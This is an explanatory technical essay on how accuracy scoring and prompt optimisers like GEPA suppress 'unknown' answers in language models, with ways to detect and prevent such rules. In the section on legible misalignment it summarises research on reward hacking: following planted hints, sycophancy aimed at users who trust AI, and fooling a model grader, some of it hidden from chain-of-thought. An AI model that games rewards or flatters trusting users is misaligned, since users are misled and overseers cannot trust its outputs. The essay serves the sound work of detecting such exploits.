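Suppose the property firm's model is checking whether two leases allow pets. The first lease has no clause about pets, so "unknown" is the correct answer, however much the reader knows. The second has a pet clause, but a stain on the scan hides the key word. The correct answer there is "yes" or "no", and a model that replies "I don't know" is abstaining, which means declining to answer a question that has an answer.

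Models often use the same word for both, as the task model did in the logic puzzles. Banning the word removes both uses, but only removing the first can lower the score, which is why there is a break-even condition.

### Why accuracy never rewards abstaining

Let p be the chance that the model's best guess is right. If a correct answer scores one, and wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, the expected scores are:

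abstaining: 0

answering: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Forbidding abstention can't lower the expected score, because p is never negative, and it raises the score whenever a guess has any chance of being right. Neither line includes prevalence, so the incentive is the same on a test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" leases. Balanced accuracy doesn't remove the incentive, since a right guess raises recall for its class and a wrong one doesn't lower recall for any class.

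An experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and left the rest unanswered. With an added instruction never to abstain, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were correct, but an optimiser selecting by accuracy would keep the instruction.

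The two-line argument assumes that the ban doesn't change the model's other answers, which isn't guaranteed. The older o4-mini already answered 97% of the questions, and the same instruction lowered its accuracy from 20.6% to 20.2%.

An optimiser that selects by accuracy can also reject a useful change. In the same paper, GPT-5 answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Its wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, but its accuracy fell from 49% to 42%.

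### Scoring with a confidence threshold

The *Nature* paper developed an argument from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which traces confident false statements to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns from a large body of text, where some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The second stage could teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers judge their models by benchmarks that seldom reward this. Of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth could rate it below a reply containing factual errors.

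They therefore propose changing how the main benchmarks keep score, instead of adding more tests for false statements. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2), and the expected score is 4p − 3. A model that is 90% sure gains 0.6 points on average by answering. At 75% it breaks even, and at 50% it loses a whole point. By this measure, the instruction never to abstain would have lowered GPT-5-mini's total from about −46 to −208 points per 100 questions.

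The property firm could derive t from its own costs. If a made-up pet policy costs k times as much as having someone look up the answer, answering is worthwhile when (1 − p)k is less than 1, which means p is above 1 − 1/k. So t is 1 − 1/k, or 0.75 when k = 4.

The firm would also need separate replies for its two troublesome leases. "The lease doesn't mention pets" is a claim about the lease, so it should earn 1 point if true and lose 3 if false. "I can't tell" should earn 0. If "unknown" covers both, the scorer can't reward the correct uses without knowing which leases don't mention pets, and can't distinguish a wrong conclusion from an admission of doubt.

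### Do models follow the threshold?

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty depends on the task and the user, which makes any threshold for a general benchmark somewhat arbitrary. This matters less to someone tuning a prompt for one job, who can estimate how much harm errors would do there. The *Nature* paper adds that real users rarely state a threshold, and that sorting replies into correct, wrong and abstaining has no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess".

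A more serious problem is that models may not act on the threshold. The *Nature* paper tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with the scoring rule stated in the prompt. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that smaller open models responded more weakly to the stated stakes. The main experiment tested 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of training. At t = 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, the stakes had almost no effect, and raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points.

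Better estimates of confidence would have allowed more answers. Moon also asked each model whether its own answer was correct, converted the response into a probability using labelled examples, and applied the threshold in code outside the model. At t = 0.5, this method answered 46% of the questions, compared with 7% for the models with the added line, and 71% of its answers were right. The advantage depended on suitable labelled examples. When the examples came from one set of trivia questions and the test questions from another, the external threshold at 0.75 scored worse than never answering.

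These results suggest that threshold scoring could push a prompt optimiser towards the opposite blanket rule. Under the plain scoring rule at t = 0.75, all 12 of Moon's models scored below zero. With the extra line, they averaged slightly above zero, mostly by not answering. An optimiser selecting by that score would probably keep the line, and the firm would get a model that hardly ever answers. That may be the right outcome if the model is that unreliable, but it doesn't mean the model has learned which questions to decline.

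### Training a model's weights

Most of the evidence about rewards and abstention comes from training that changes a model's weights. It is relevant to the incentive to abstain, but a prompt optimiser changes only the prompt's wording.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions a model shouldn't answer definitively. Most have a false premise, lack a necessary detail or have no agreed answer, so the benchmark mainly tests whether models respond "unknown" when that is the right answer. Its questions about events after a model's training are closer to true abstention.

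On questions where they should have abstained, two models trained to reason at length did so 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from. The gap also appeared in maths and science, where researchers had deleted information needed to solve some problems and the reasoning models often invented what was missing. Letting one of these models reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

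Tülu 3's developers released a version of the model from each stage of training, and comparing these versions gives a clue to the cause. The model got worse at abstaining in the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that such a clear-cut reward affects how models treat unanswerable questions. If every training problem has a solution, "unknown" is never the correct answer during training, and a model loses nothing by always answering. The models studied date from 2024 and early 2025, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones.

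A different reward can avoid much of this damage. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Their reward was

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts. For an answer with a true chance p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, and it is then p². The model therefore does best by choosing its most probable answer and reporting its confidence honestly.

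Not every penalty for misplaced confidence works. A logarithmic penalty can make a model score higher by getting a question wrong on purpose. An answer with a 50% chance of being right scores about −0.19 on average, even with honest confidence, while a wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0.

Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs. The table compares their reward with the usual reward, which depends only on correctness. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct.

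| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The added term lowered accuracy on the training task by about one point and greatly improved calibration. Training with the correctness reward made calibration worse on the other datasets. Neither reward gives the model credit for abstaining, but the one with the added term gives users a confidence figure they can apply their own threshold to, although an average error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still large.

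Training directly on threshold scores has had mixed results. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried several versions of this training on Qwen3-14B, but none of their changes to the method brought a consistent gain. They had more success with a separately trained selector that decided whether to release the original model's answers. Compared with a filter based on the model's own confidence, the selector raised the share of TriviaQA questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second dataset, NQ-Open, the selector still scored lower than a system that never answers.

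### What prompt optimisers do to abstention

Optimisers can find prompts that change how often a model declines to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), telling Gemma 3 27B to answer only if its confidence was above a stated threshold had little effect at most thresholds. In a single round of rewriting, the researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the instruction and kept the one that produced the most abstention. At a threshold of 100%, this paraphrase made Gemma abstain on every question.

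A full optimiser can also write rules that protect an unusual answer. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) describes algebra prompts written by GEPA that came to include a procedure for "Handling False Statements", so that the model wouldn't invent proofs of them.

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, provide the closest test of how the mix of questions affects such rules. They used GEPA to tune prompts for questions with false premises, either alone or mixed with normal questions. A second model rated each reply from 1 to 5, giving high marks for correcting a false premise and for leaving a true one alone. GEPA was among the best methods on false premises, but in almost all settings, methods that improved on false premises did worse on normal questions.

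The researchers then estimated how common false premises are in practice, and found them in about 13% of 100 real user questions, a much smaller share than in many benchmarks. At that rate, a one-point gain on false premises offsets a loss of only 0.15 points on normal questions, and the plain prompt that GEPA had started from came out ahead. This is the lease problem in reverse, because the response is rare in use but overrepresented in testing. The optimiser isn't the only cause, since methods without one had the same trade-off. Wang and colleagues attribute the trade-off to models that reject true premises they can't verify.

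None of these studies ran a prompt optimiser for plain accuracy and measured how the model's abstention rate changed, and none ran one with the threshold score. The closest evidence for plain accuracy is the hand-written instruction given to GPT-5-mini, which shows what an optimiser could gain but not how often one would find such an instruction.

An optimiser might also suppress abstention through an instruction that doesn't mention it. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to abstain according to a stated threshold, and at a threshold of 0.75 it answered 1% of questions. When the prompt also included "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 93%. Optimisers often add length instructions for good reasons, and someone checking this prompt for a ban on "I don't know" wouldn't find one.

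## Detecting a suppression rule

A prompt can suppress an answer without mentioning it, so it makes sense to examine the task model's answers before reading the prompt itself.

### Counting the answers

The quickest check is to count how often the task model gives each answer under the old prompt and under the new one. This needs no labels and uses every question. In the worked example with 2,000 questions, the model answered "unknown" 35% of the time before the ban and never after it. On a validation set of 50 questions, that would be a drop from 17 or 18 "unknown" answers to zero, which is far too large to be chance.

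A drop alone doesn't prove suppression, because a model that overuses "unknown" ought to use it less. The more careful prompt imagined for the same example cut the share from 35% to 10%, which was also the answer's prevalence. A share well below the prevalence is more suspicious. Every correct "unknown" is also a use of "unknown", so

recall ≤ share of "unknown" answers / prevalence

If the property firm's model returns "unknown" for 1% of leases and 5% of leases are silent, its recall on silent leases is at most 20%. A matching rate doesn't guarantee high recall, because a model that returns "unknown" for exactly 5% of leases may be returning it for the wrong ones.

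A confusion matrix would show this, but it needs labelled examples, and a rare class has few. A validation set of 50 questions with 10% prevalence holds about five rare cases. Suppose the new prompt gets none of the five right. A model with true recall R fails on all five with probability (1 − R)⁵, and the exact 95% interval includes every R for which this is at least 2.5%. The upper limit is therefore

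1 − 0.025^(1/5) ≈ 0.52

A total ban would produce a score of zero out of five, but so could a model that still recognises half of the unanswerable questions. If the model gets none right out of 20 rare cases, the upper confidence limit on the share it recognises falls to 17%, and with none right out of 50 it falls to 7%.

Running both prompts on the same questions makes the comparison more sensitive, because only the questions whose result changes matter. If the two prompts were equally accurate on rare cases, each change would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. Five losses and no gains would occur by chance 6.3% of the time (counting five gains and no losses as equally extreme), and six losses and no gains 3.1% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, five rare cases are therefore too few to establish a drop in recall, even if the old prompt got all of them right and the new one gets none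 right.

The table shows roughly how many rare cases are needed for at least an 80% chance of detecting a drop in recall from 80%. The lower figure in each range applies if the new prompt gets some of the old prompt's correct cases wrong and fixes none of its errors. The higher figure applies if the two prompts' results on a given case are unrelated.

| Recall under the new prompt | Rare cases needed | Total questions at 10% prevalence | At 1% prevalence |
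|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 90 | 900 |
| 50% | 25 to 45 | 250 to 450 | 2,500 to 4,500 |
| 70% | 80 to 300 | 800 to 3,000 | 8,000 to 30,000 |

About ten rare cases are enough to catch a complete ban that the task model obeys, and a few dozen will catch a strong discouragement. Most validation sets have too few rare cases to detect small declines. Running the same five leases ten times doesn't help much, because the 50 answers show how consistently the model handles those five leases, not how it would handle others.

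Some tasks contain more rare cases than their scores suggest. Each Web of Lies puzzle asks about three people, so the 120 test puzzles that Melcer and colleagues used contain 360 separate answers. If one answer in ten were "unknown", there would be 36 rare cases, enough for a fair chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 50%. Answers within a puzzle depend on one another, which weakens the test somewhat. Anyone who has saved the model's outputs can do this count without running the model again.

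### Rescoring with more rare cases

Recall on "unknown" depends only on the unanswerable questions, so a test set for measuring it doesn't need to match how often they occur naturally. If the firm has another way to find leases that don't contain the answer, it doesn't have to label 900 leases to get 45 of that kind.

How the firm finds leases that are silent on pets affects the result. Searching for leases that never use the words "pet" or "animal" is quick, but it finds the easiest cases. It misses the lease that mentions barking dogs in a noise clause but never says whether a tenant may keep one, where a suppression rule could lead the model to invent a policy. The firm could also delete the pet clause from ordinary leases, but it would have to check that no other clause refers to it. For logic puzzles, a program can add two people who vouch for each other and are mentioned by nobody else,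 then confirm by exhaustive search that both remain undetermined.

If the firm has no new cases, it can use its existing results to estimate accuracy on a different mix of questions, because accuracy is the average of the recall for each answer, weighted by how common that answer is. In the example of the 100 leases, the seed prompt got 80% of the silent leases and 87.4% of the others right. The prompt with the suppression rule got none of the silent leases right and all of the others.

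| Share of silent leases | Accuracy, seed prompt | Accuracy, with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87.0% | 95.0% |
| 15% | 86.3% | 85.0% |
| 30% | 85.2% | 70.0% |
| 50% | 83.7% | 50.0% |

The seed prompt's accuracy barely changes as the share of silent leases rises, while the optimised prompt's accuracy falls by a full point for every point of increase. The warning sign is that the decline became much steeper during optimisation. A steep decline alone wouldn't be conclusive, because silent leases might be equally hard for both prompts.

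Reweighting adds no information about the rare cases. Raising the share of silent leases from 5% to 30% multiplies the weight of each one by six, so a single lease moves the projected score by six points. The seed prompt's 80% recall comes from only five leases and has a standard error of about 18 points, which alone makes the 85.2% in the table uncertain by more than five points. The projection also assumes that the model would do equally well on the silent leases in the new mix. Testing on forty real silent leases would give a better estimate than reweighting five.

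### Reading the prompt for universal claims

The next step is to search the prompt for the name of the rare answer and for words such as "always", "never", "every" and "must". In the final logic-puzzle prompt that Melcer and colleagues print, "always" and "never" appear seven times in all. Six of these uses push the task model towards a definite answer and the other is about showing its reasoning, so a search for those two words alone would have led almost directly to the rule.

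It would have missed other lines with the same message. In the first section, the people in the question "MUST be determined", and in the seventh, any temptation to write "unknown" is "a warning sign". A search that includes "must" and "unknown" finds both. The word "unknown" appears nine times, and apart from the demand for an exhaustive search, none of those passages explains when the answer would be right. Any prompt is worth checking for this omission, because instructions for using an answer well normally include when it is correct.

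Any universal claim found in a prompt needs testing against labelled examples. The order "Never answer 'unknown'" can't be true or false, but it rests on the assumption that "unknown" is never correct or never worth getting right. One silent lease refutes the first assumption. A single puzzle labelled "unknown" would have refuted the traced prompt's claim that the people in the question always have determinable truth values. Finding no counterexample is much weaker evidence. If none of 50 labelled leases is silent, up to 7% of all leases could still be, by the same calculation as before.

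### Do optimised prompts reveal their tricks?

Reading an optimised prompt is useful only if the wording reveals what the optimiser has exploited. *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, updated June 2026) tested this by comparing GEPA with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to earn more reward. The comparison used three environments, each built with a deliberate flaw in its reward.

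| Environment | Task | How to exploit the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions, half of which include a hint towards a wrong answer | Follow the hint when there is one |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Reply to simulated users who ask about false or speculative ideas | Agree with users whose history shows that they trust AI advice uncritically |
| Word Chain | Link words through common phrases (rock, roll, dice), then criticise the result | Insist that the chain is sound, because a model grader reads the criticism and rejects links with admitted flaws |

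In all three environments, a significant majority of the GEPA-optimised prompts that caused frequent exploitation described the exploit. Models trained by reinforcement learning that used the exploits at similar rates mentioned them less consistently in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering.

In Targeted Sycophancy, one GEPA prompt sorted users into sceptics and believers according to how they had treated earlier advice. It told the model to debunk a sceptic's suspicion and to treat a believer's as "objectively true". By contrast, the models trained by reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned that they were treating users differently according to trust, though they sometimes admitted in their reasoning that they didn't share the user's delusion.

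The comparison somewhat favours prompts, because Biddulph and Carroll chose environments in which a model can use the exploit without reasoning about it. But Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) also start from the finding that models trained with reinforcement learning can exploit misleading cues, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular wrong answer, without disclosing it. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, they propose training models to acknowledge such cues before reinforcement learning begins.

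None of the three environments involved a rare answer, and a suppression rule may be harder to recognise than these exploits. Most readers would object at once to the policy in the sycophancy prompt. The logic-puzzle prompt contains nothing about "unknown" being rare, or about sacrificing a few puzzles to gain others. Its false description of the puzzles makes the rule look like sensible advice. A reader looking for signs of cheating could easily approve it, so comparing it with labelled examples matters more than judging its tone.

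Even a readable prompt also doesn't show how it was produced. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues call GEPA's optimisation process a black box and propose attaching a labelled hypothesis to each change. In one test with a defective seed prompt, GEPA lowered accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems from 23.81% to 13.50%. A simple partial remedy is to save every version of the prompt and its feedback. The practitioner can then find the version at which "unknown" answers became scarce, compare it with the previous one, and read the feedback that led to the edit.

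### Editing out the exploit

Biddulph and Carroll also had a language model delete the parts of optimised prompts that described the exploit and keep the rest, which they call prompt sanitisation. Afterwards, the reward that GEPA had been maximising generally fell, the exploit became less frequent, and performance on the intended task improved. The optimised prompts evidently contained useful advice as well as exploits.

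A suppression rule should show the same pattern. Removing the ban in the 2,000-question example would lower accuracy from 70.2% to 64.7%. A team that watches only accuracy would record this as a regression and probably restore the ban. Judging the edit requires measuring recall for each answer or the harm that errors cause.

Biddulph and Carroll also developed a method for shortening prompts by removing instructions that don't contribute to the reward, because these distract the reader. As an illustration, they shortened and then sanitised the sycophancy prompt, which left little more than advice to reply that "there is no scientific evidence", cite psychology or stress, and recommend something professional, such as therapy. This reply was only for sceptics in the original prompt but is for all users in the edited one. That suits an environment where users ask about false or speculative ideas,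 but in real use it would also dismiss the occasional tenant whose landlord had in fact hidden a camera. Removing one exploit can leave another kind of blanket rule behind, so the edited prompt should go through the same checks as the original.

In a few cases in the experiments, the editing model removed the main description of an exploit but left phrases that still encouraged it. One phrase described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made the model copy the script's answer more often when the hint in a question was a fake grading script. Another recommended jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which tended to make the model endorse users' delusions with pseudoscience. Worked examples of the exploit had a similar effect. The edited prompts still caused some exploitation, but less than the originals.

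A practitioner who deletes "never answer 'unknown'" from a lease prompt should count the answers again, because other parts of the prompt may still suppress "unknown". These might be worked examples that all end in "yes" or "no", or a line asking for a one-word verdict. The practitioner can only tell whether they have this effect from the task model's behaviour.

The second limit is that an optimised prompt might not mention a habit the model already had. An early version of Word Chain asked the model to judge its phrases "with a ruthlessly critical eye". Even before optimisation, the model often wrote no criticism, so GEPA didn't need to add an instruction to hide flaws. Biddulph and Carroll fixed the environment by asking the model for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid.

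A task model that never says "unknown" under the seed prompt poses the same problem. The optimiser has no need to add a rule, so the final prompt contains none, and recall doesn't change after optimisation. The only sign is that recall is zero both times, so the first check should include the absolute figures as well as the difference.

A clean prompt is also weak evidence that the score can't be gamed. In two of the three environments, no optimised prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. The gap narrowed when GEPA was given examples from a model already trained by reinforcement learning, so the ordinary search had missed strategies that a prompt could at least partly express.

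### Removing parts of the prompt

Ablation can connect a change in behaviour to particular lines. But as the logic-puzzle ablation showed, accuracy alone doesn't reveal whether a section helps by discouraging "unknown" or by improving the reasoning. The remedy is to compute recall for each answer as well, which requires no further model calls once the answers exist. The prompt ablation by Melcer and colleagues used about 16 million input tokens and 19 million output tokens, or roughly $330 at the prices they quote, and recall could have been computed from those same outputs.

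Optimised prompts tend to repeat themselves, so it is better to group lines by what they do than by the section they stand in. For the logic puzzles, one group would contain every claim that the answers are determinable and every warning against "unknown", wherever they occur. The other would contain the advice on searching. Including or leaving out each group gives four prompts:

| | With search advice | Without search advice |
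|---|---|---|
| With the claims and warnings | The full prompt | Pressure to commit only |
| Without them | Better reasoning only | Neither |

If the gain came from the ban, removing the claims should raise recall on "unknown" and lower accuracy on the other puzzles, with or without the search advice. If it came from better reasoning, removing the claims should lower accuracy only slightly, and the search advice should help even without them. The gain might also require both the claims and the search advice, and a test that removes one section at a time can't distinguish that from a gain produced by only one of them. Running each prompt five times on the 120 test puzzles would require a quarter as many answers as the original ablation.

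Another test is to add only the suspicious line to the seed prompt. If "unknown" disappears from the answers, the line is enough to suppress it. If it doesn't, the line may still contribute in combination with others. Both tests are unreliable when there are few rare cases, so a section that seems harmless on five of them may still suppress the answer.

The result also applies only to the task model that gave the answers. Pandey, Ye and Li (2026) found that gains from GEPA prompts on scientific reasoning often depended on heuristics specific to one model, so a firm that changes models should at least count the answers again.

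### Language models as auditors

A company with hundreds of optimised prompts may want a language model to check them. The judge in *PrefPO*, which looked for unnecessary restrictions, flagged 12.8% of prompts that no optimiser had touched. If suppression rules are rare, false alarms at that rate can outnumber correct flags. Suppose that 50 prompts in 1,000 contain a suppression rule, and that a judge catches 45 of them but also flags 12.8% of the other 950. It would raise 167 flags, of which only 27% would be right. Its accuracy would be 87%, lower than the 95% for a judge that approves every prompt. The judge is still useful, because reading 167 prompts is much less work than reading 1,000.

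Repeating the judgement won't remove errors that the judge makes consistently. *PrefPO* found this in a related task, where the same judge model graded prompts for readability, precision and ease of maintenance. Its repeated scores agreed closely with one another (0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their correlation with human scores was only 0.36. The 16 human raters hardly agreed among themselves either (0.17), so their scores were a weak standard for judging the model. People who have the labels should agree more often on whether a prompt wrongly forbids an answer, because that is a more factual question than whether the prompt is readable.

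Without labels, an auditing model has the same problem as the critic that started the logic-puzzle rule. If it reads that the puzzles always have definitive answers, it may have no evidence to the contrary. Asking the auditor for a list is more reliable than asking it for a verdict. It would quote every line that mentions an allowed answer or makes a universal claim, and restate each as something the data could contradict. A program can then search the labels for counterexamples, and a false alarm leads only to one unnecessary search. The auditor can still miss an indirect phrase, as the editing model did with the grading script. Biddulph and Carroll point out that each optimisation run produces a single prompt, which a person can reasonably be expected to read carefully.

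## Preventing it: scores, feedback and limits on edits

An optimiser keeps a suppression rule because the rule raises the score, so the most direct remedy is to change the score. Several standard alternatives give rare answers more weight than accuracy does, but on the lease task two of them are still higher with the ban than without it.

### How four other scores treat the ban

Balanced accuracy averages recall over the classes and macro-F1 averages F1, while weighted F1 counts each class in proportion to its size. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the model's answers follow the correct ones. If the model gets c of s questions right, gives answer k a total of p_k times, and k is correct t_k times, then

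MCC = (cs − Σ p_k t_k) / √[(s² − Σ p_k²)(s² − Σ t_k²)]

This score is 1 when every answer is correct and 0 when the answers are unrelated to the correct ones. The table shows all four scores, and accuracy, for the 2,000 questions and the 100 leases.

| Score | 2,000 questions, no ban | With the ban | 100 leases, seed prompt | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.7% | 70.2% | 87.0% | 95.0% |
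| Balanced accuracy | 68.7% | 52.0% | 85.1% | 66.7% |
| Macro-F1 | 60.6% | 49.3% | 74.7% | 64.9% |
| Weighted F1 | 69.4% | 66.5% | 90.0% | 92.6% |
| MCC | 0.512 | 0.466 | 0.785 | 0.903 |

On the 2,000 questions, all four alternatives fall when the ban is added. On the leases, however, weighted F1 and the Matthews coefficient rise along with accuracy. The F1 for "unknown" drops from 38% to zero there, but it has only 5% of the weight, so this lowers weighted F1 by 1.9 points, while the higher F1s for "yes" and "no" raise it by 4.5. Someone who chose either score because the classes were unbalanced could still end up with the ban.

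Macro-F1 is safer, but suppressing a rare answer can still raise it. Suppose that 495 of 1,000 leases allow pets, 495 forbid them and 10 are silent. A model needlessly says "unknown" for a fifth of the leases that settle the question, gets the rest of those right, and recognises 8 of the 10 silent ones. Its precision on "unknown" is so low that the F1 for that answer is only 7%, so losing the answer entirely would barely lower macro-F1. If banning "unknown" makes the model answer all 990 leases that settle the question correctly, macro-F1 rises from 61.7% to 66.3%, while balanced accuracy falls from 80% to 66.7%.

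*Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a position paper on language models that act as judges, makes this objection more generally. It notes that accuracy, precision, F1 and macro-F1 all change with the mix of classes, and recommends balanced accuracy instead. The paper is about judges that estimate how common something is in a model's output, but the arithmetic is the same for scoring a prompt.

A ban raises balanced accuracy only if the recall gained on the other classes, added up, exceeds the recall lost on the banned one. With the earlier symbols, and equal gains on "yes" and "no", the condition is

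2fg > r

The condition no longer depends on prevalence. In the worked example, the left side is 0.3, well below the 0.8 on the right, so the ban would lower the score. But the 2 is the number of other classes, and protection weakens as that number grows. With 23 labels, a ban that adds four points of recall to each of the other 22 gains 88 points in total, more than the 80 lost by banning a label with 80% recall.

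The choice of classes to average over also matters. In *MoPrO-SD*, Sabbaghan, Gyawali and colleagues (2026) optimised prompts for deciding whether a social media post is for, against or neutral towards something, such as vaccines. The official score for one of their datasets averages F1 over "for" and "against" only, but they wisely used all three classes. If the worked example left "unknown" out of the average, the score would rise under the ban, from 73.2% to 73.9%.

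### Balanced accuracy as an average over examples

Most optimisers want a score for each example, which they then average. Balanced accuracy fits if each correct answer earns a weight that depends on its class. For n examples and K classes, with n_c examples in class c, the weight is

w_c = n / (K × n_c)

and a wrong answer earns zero. The average over all examples is

(1/n) Σ_c w_c × (correct answers in class c) = (1/K) Σ_c recall_c

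which is balanced accuracy. In the worked example, a correct "yes" or "no" earns 2,000/(3 × 900) ≈ 0.74 and a correct "unknown" earns 2,000/(3 × 200) ≈ 3.33. Without the ban, the total is 1,134 × 0.741 + 160 × 3.333 ≈ 1,373, or 68.7% of 2,000, as in the table.

F1 can't be split up like this, so a program that selects by macro-F1 has to compute it over the whole validation set, as the optimisers by Sabbaghan and colleagues and by Zhou, Chen and colleagues do.

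The current software supports weighting. DSPy's *Metrics and evaluation* describes a metric as a function that takes one labelled example and one prediction and returns a number, and the library averages those numbers. According to GEPA's documentation, the program sums the scores on a small batch to decide whether a rewrite enters the pool, averages them over the validation set, and works best with scores that can be summed. DSPy's built-in F1 function measures how many words an answer shares with a reference text and doesn't take classes into account.

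According to DSPy's *GEPA in depth*, examples that score 1.0 are dropped by default from the batch that the optimiser model reads, so that it concentrates on failures. If the weights are scaled so that the largest is 1, a correct "unknown" scores 1.0 and is dropped, while a correct "yes" scores 0.22, stays in the batch and looks like a poor result. The practitioner can turn this filter off and have the metric return a sentence stating whether the answer was right.

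Weighting protects the final choice of prompt better than it protects entry to the pool. In a batch of three with one "unknown" question, losing that answer lowers the score by 3.33, while fixing the other two raises it by at most 1.48, so a ban on "unknown" that loses the answer can't enter the pool. But most batches of three contain no "unknown" question, so weighting can't block the ban there.

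Balanced accuracy is moderately noisier than accuracy. On 50 validation questions, five of them unanswerable, one unanswerable question moves balanced accuracy by 6.7 points and one answerable question moves it by about 1.5. The standard error for the original prompt is about 7.7 points, compared with 6.8 for accuracy. If only 1% of questions were unanswerable, a set of 50 would probably contain none, and the weight for that class would be undefined.

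A validation set with equal numbers of examples from every class has the same effect without weights, because plain accuracy on it is balanced accuracy. To build one, the firm must discard common examples or find more examples of the rare classes.

### The opposite exploit

Balanced accuracy treats "unknown" as if it were the correct answer to a third of the questions, and an optimiser can exploit that too. Suppose a new prompt makes the model say "unknown" more often, so that r rises from 0.8 to 1 and f from 0.3 to 0.4. The model now says "unknown" to all 200 unanswerable questions, but also to 720 answerable ones, up from 540. Accuracy falls from 64.7% to 58.6%, but balanced accuracy rises from 68.7% to 69.3%, so the optimiser keeps the prompt.

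The weights explain why. A correct "unknown" is worth 4.5 times as much as a correct "yes". For a question on which the model's definite answer would be right 90% of the time if the question is answerable at all, "unknown" has the higher expected score as soon as the chance that the question is unanswerable exceeds

0.9/(4.5 + 0.9) ≈ 17%

Optimising for this score therefore naturally leads to a prompt that tells the model to say "unknown" at the slightest doubt. On this example, such a prompt lowers all the other scores: macro-F1 to 56.9%, weighted F1 to 64.3% and the Matthews coefficient to 0.484.

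Neither direction is wrong in itself. Balanced accuracy is the right score for someone who thinks missing one silent lease is as bad as mishandling N ordinary ones, where N is the number of ordinary leases for each silent one. The harms would match that ratio only by coincidence, so it is better to start from how much harm each kind of error does.

### Scoring by what errors cost

A penalty-based score depends on which answer was given as well as whether it was right. The table compares four prompts on the 2,000 questions, using the earlier penalties of 1 for a needless "unknown" and k for a wrong "yes" or "no". The selective prompt is the hypothetical one from earlier, under which the model keeps "unknown" for the 200 questions where it has checked every possibility and answers "yes" or "no" on the other 500.

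| Prompt | Accuracy | Needless "unknown" | Wrong "yes" or "no" | Penalty, k = 1.5 | Penalty, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.7% | 540 | 166 | 789 | 1,038 |
| Ban | 70.2% | 0 | 596 | 894 | 1,788 |
| Hesitant | 58.6% | 720 | 108 | 882 | 1,044 |
| Selective | 75.0% | 70 | 431 | 716.5 | 1,363 |

At k = 1.5, the selective prompt is best. At k = 3, the original is best, even though the selective prompt is ten points more accurate. This is because the selective prompt makes the model guess on questions where it is right only half the time. The two prompts tie at k ≈ 1.8. The ban is worse than the selective prompt at both k = 1.5 and k = 3.

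These penalties are per-example scores, so they work in DSPy without workarounds, but an optimiser could exploit them if they are negative. If the metric fails on an example, for instance because it can't parse the model's answer, DSPy records a score of 0 by default. When every error has a negative score, 0 is the best score available, so prompts that produce unreadable answers could score well. Using 1 − penalty/k avoids this. At k = 3, a correct answer scores 1, a needless "unknown" 0.67 and a wrong definite answer 0.

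Choosing k is the difficult part. A firm can estimate it by comparing the cost of a typical dispute over a pet with the cost of five minutes of someone's time, then check whether the ranking of prompts changes across plausible values of k. Even an uncertain estimate is better than using accuracy, which is equivalent to setting k to 1. None of the prompt-optimisation studies discussed here selected prompts using costs estimated from a real use, so the case for doing so rests on decision theory.

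### A minimum recall for each class

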